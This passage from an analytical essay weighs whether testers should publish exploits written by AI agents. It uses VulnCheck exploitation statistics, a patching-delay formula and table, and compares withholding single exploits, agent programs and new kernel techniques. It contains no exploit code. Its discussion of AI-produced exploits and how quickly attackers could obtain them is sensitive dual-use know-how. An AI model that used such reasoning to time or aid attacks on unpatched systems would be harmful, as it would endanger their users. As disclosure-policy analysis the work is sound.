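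This difference does not show what publication caused. Researchers tend to write exploits for serious flaws in popular products, and criminals would also choose those flaws. Some researchers write exploits after an attack has made the flaw famous. Each of the 50 flaws at the top of VulnCheck's list for 2025 had at least 20 working public exploits, but we would expect that whether the exploits attracted attackers or the attacks prompted people to write exploits. If VulnCheck used the number of exploits to choose the 50, part of the association results from that choice.

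Ransomware attackers often manage without public exploit code. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were first identified through zero-day exploitation. Publication could not have started those attacks, though it may have brought in more groups afterwards. About a third of the ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the attackers must have written their own or obtained them privately.

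A convincing study would compare similar flaws with and without a published exploit, and count attacks before and after each exploit's release. It would also have to separate working exploits from the rest. VulnCheck attributes much of the growth in exploit code to AI-generated material, some of which does not work or is misleading. Averaging over all that code probably understates the effect of a working exploit. An attacker sorting through thousands of doubtful exploits would value one from a benchmark more, because the tester has already shown that it works.

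The 4% figure still gives a sense of scale. If publication caused all of those attacks, releasing exploits for 100 similar flaws would lead attackers to use about four of them, so a small study would have a fair chance of causing no attacks. At the same rate, releasing exploits for all 948 flaws in OpenAI's kernel project would lead attackers to use about 38. The real number could be much lower, because kernel exploits need an existing foothold on the machine, or much higher, because OpenAI's exploits are probably better than most public code.

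### What a delay is worth

Both sides of the argument are partly about time. If a tester withholds an exploit and attackers build their own *d* days later, the people who benefit most are those who patch in between. With a constant patching rate, a median patching time of *m* days and publication otherwise planned for day *s*, their share of all the systems that were originally vulnerable is

2^(−*s*/*m*) − 2^(−(*s*+*d*)/*m*).

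The table uses Moody's median of 107 days and publication on day 7.

| Time attackers would need to get their own exploit | Share of systems patched before they have it |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.6% |
| 7 days | 4% |
| 30 days | 17% |
| 90 days | 42% |
| They never get one | 96%, eventually |

These are upper limits on the number of systems that secrecy could protect, since attackers would not reach every vulnerable system even with an exploit. If attackers needed no time, as Silvanovich assumes, the benefit would be zero. The first row may be about right for a famous flaw that several capable groups are already studying. The last row is more accurate for the many flaws that nobody would otherwise attack.

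The same formula can be applied to Anthropic's Windows exploits, whose patches were probably 118 to 146 days old when the company published its results. If GLM 5.3 gave attackers the same ability about 80 days later, withholding the exploits would have given users of about 16% to 19% of the originally vulnerable systems time to patch. This is a modest benefit for each flaw, but Windows runs on so many computers that it could still help many people.

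A tester usually can't know the delay *d*, but some signs help. Existing attacks, a working public exploit, or a simple flaw in a popular web application suggests a short delay. A flaw that the public models repeatedly failed to exploit suggests a longer one, at least until better models come out.

### Exploits, programs and techniques

The argument that attackers would have the exploit anyway applies differently to the other things a tester might withhold.

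| Item | How an attacker could get it otherwise | What makes it less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for one flaw | Build it from the patch | Users install the patch |
| Prompt or agent program | Write one, or use an existing tool | Free tools become as good |
| General technique | Discover it independently | Developers build a defence against it |

An exploit for one flaw loses its value fastest where software updates itself. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. If the same share of the remaining vulnerable systems were patched each day, a 27-day median would leave about 10% open after 90 days and almost none after a year. Moody's 107-day median would leave 56% open after 90 days and about 9% after a year.

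Patching a flaw does not make an agent program less useful, because the program can be pointed at new flaws. There were 16,949 new CVE records in October 2026 alone.

Attackers can easily find or write a substitute for an ordinary agent program. The GPT-4 study's program had 91 lines, and criminals were running exploit_agent by November 2026. Withholding a simple prompt or program today probably protects very few people, and it makes the study harder to check. Withholding makes more sense for a program that is much better than anything attackers have. But if its strength comes mainly from a closed model, the advantage may last less than a year, since Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later.

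Withholding is most justified for new techniques. A patch shows an attacker which mistake the developers corrected, but not how to get past the software's other defences. An attacker who studied all 948 patches might learn none of the ten or more new kernel techniques that OpenAI's agents developed. A tester can report such a technique privately to the developers whose defences it defeats, and hold back the details until they have strengthened those defences and users have the new version. That may take much longer than fixing a single flaw, and some techniques may have no complete remedy.
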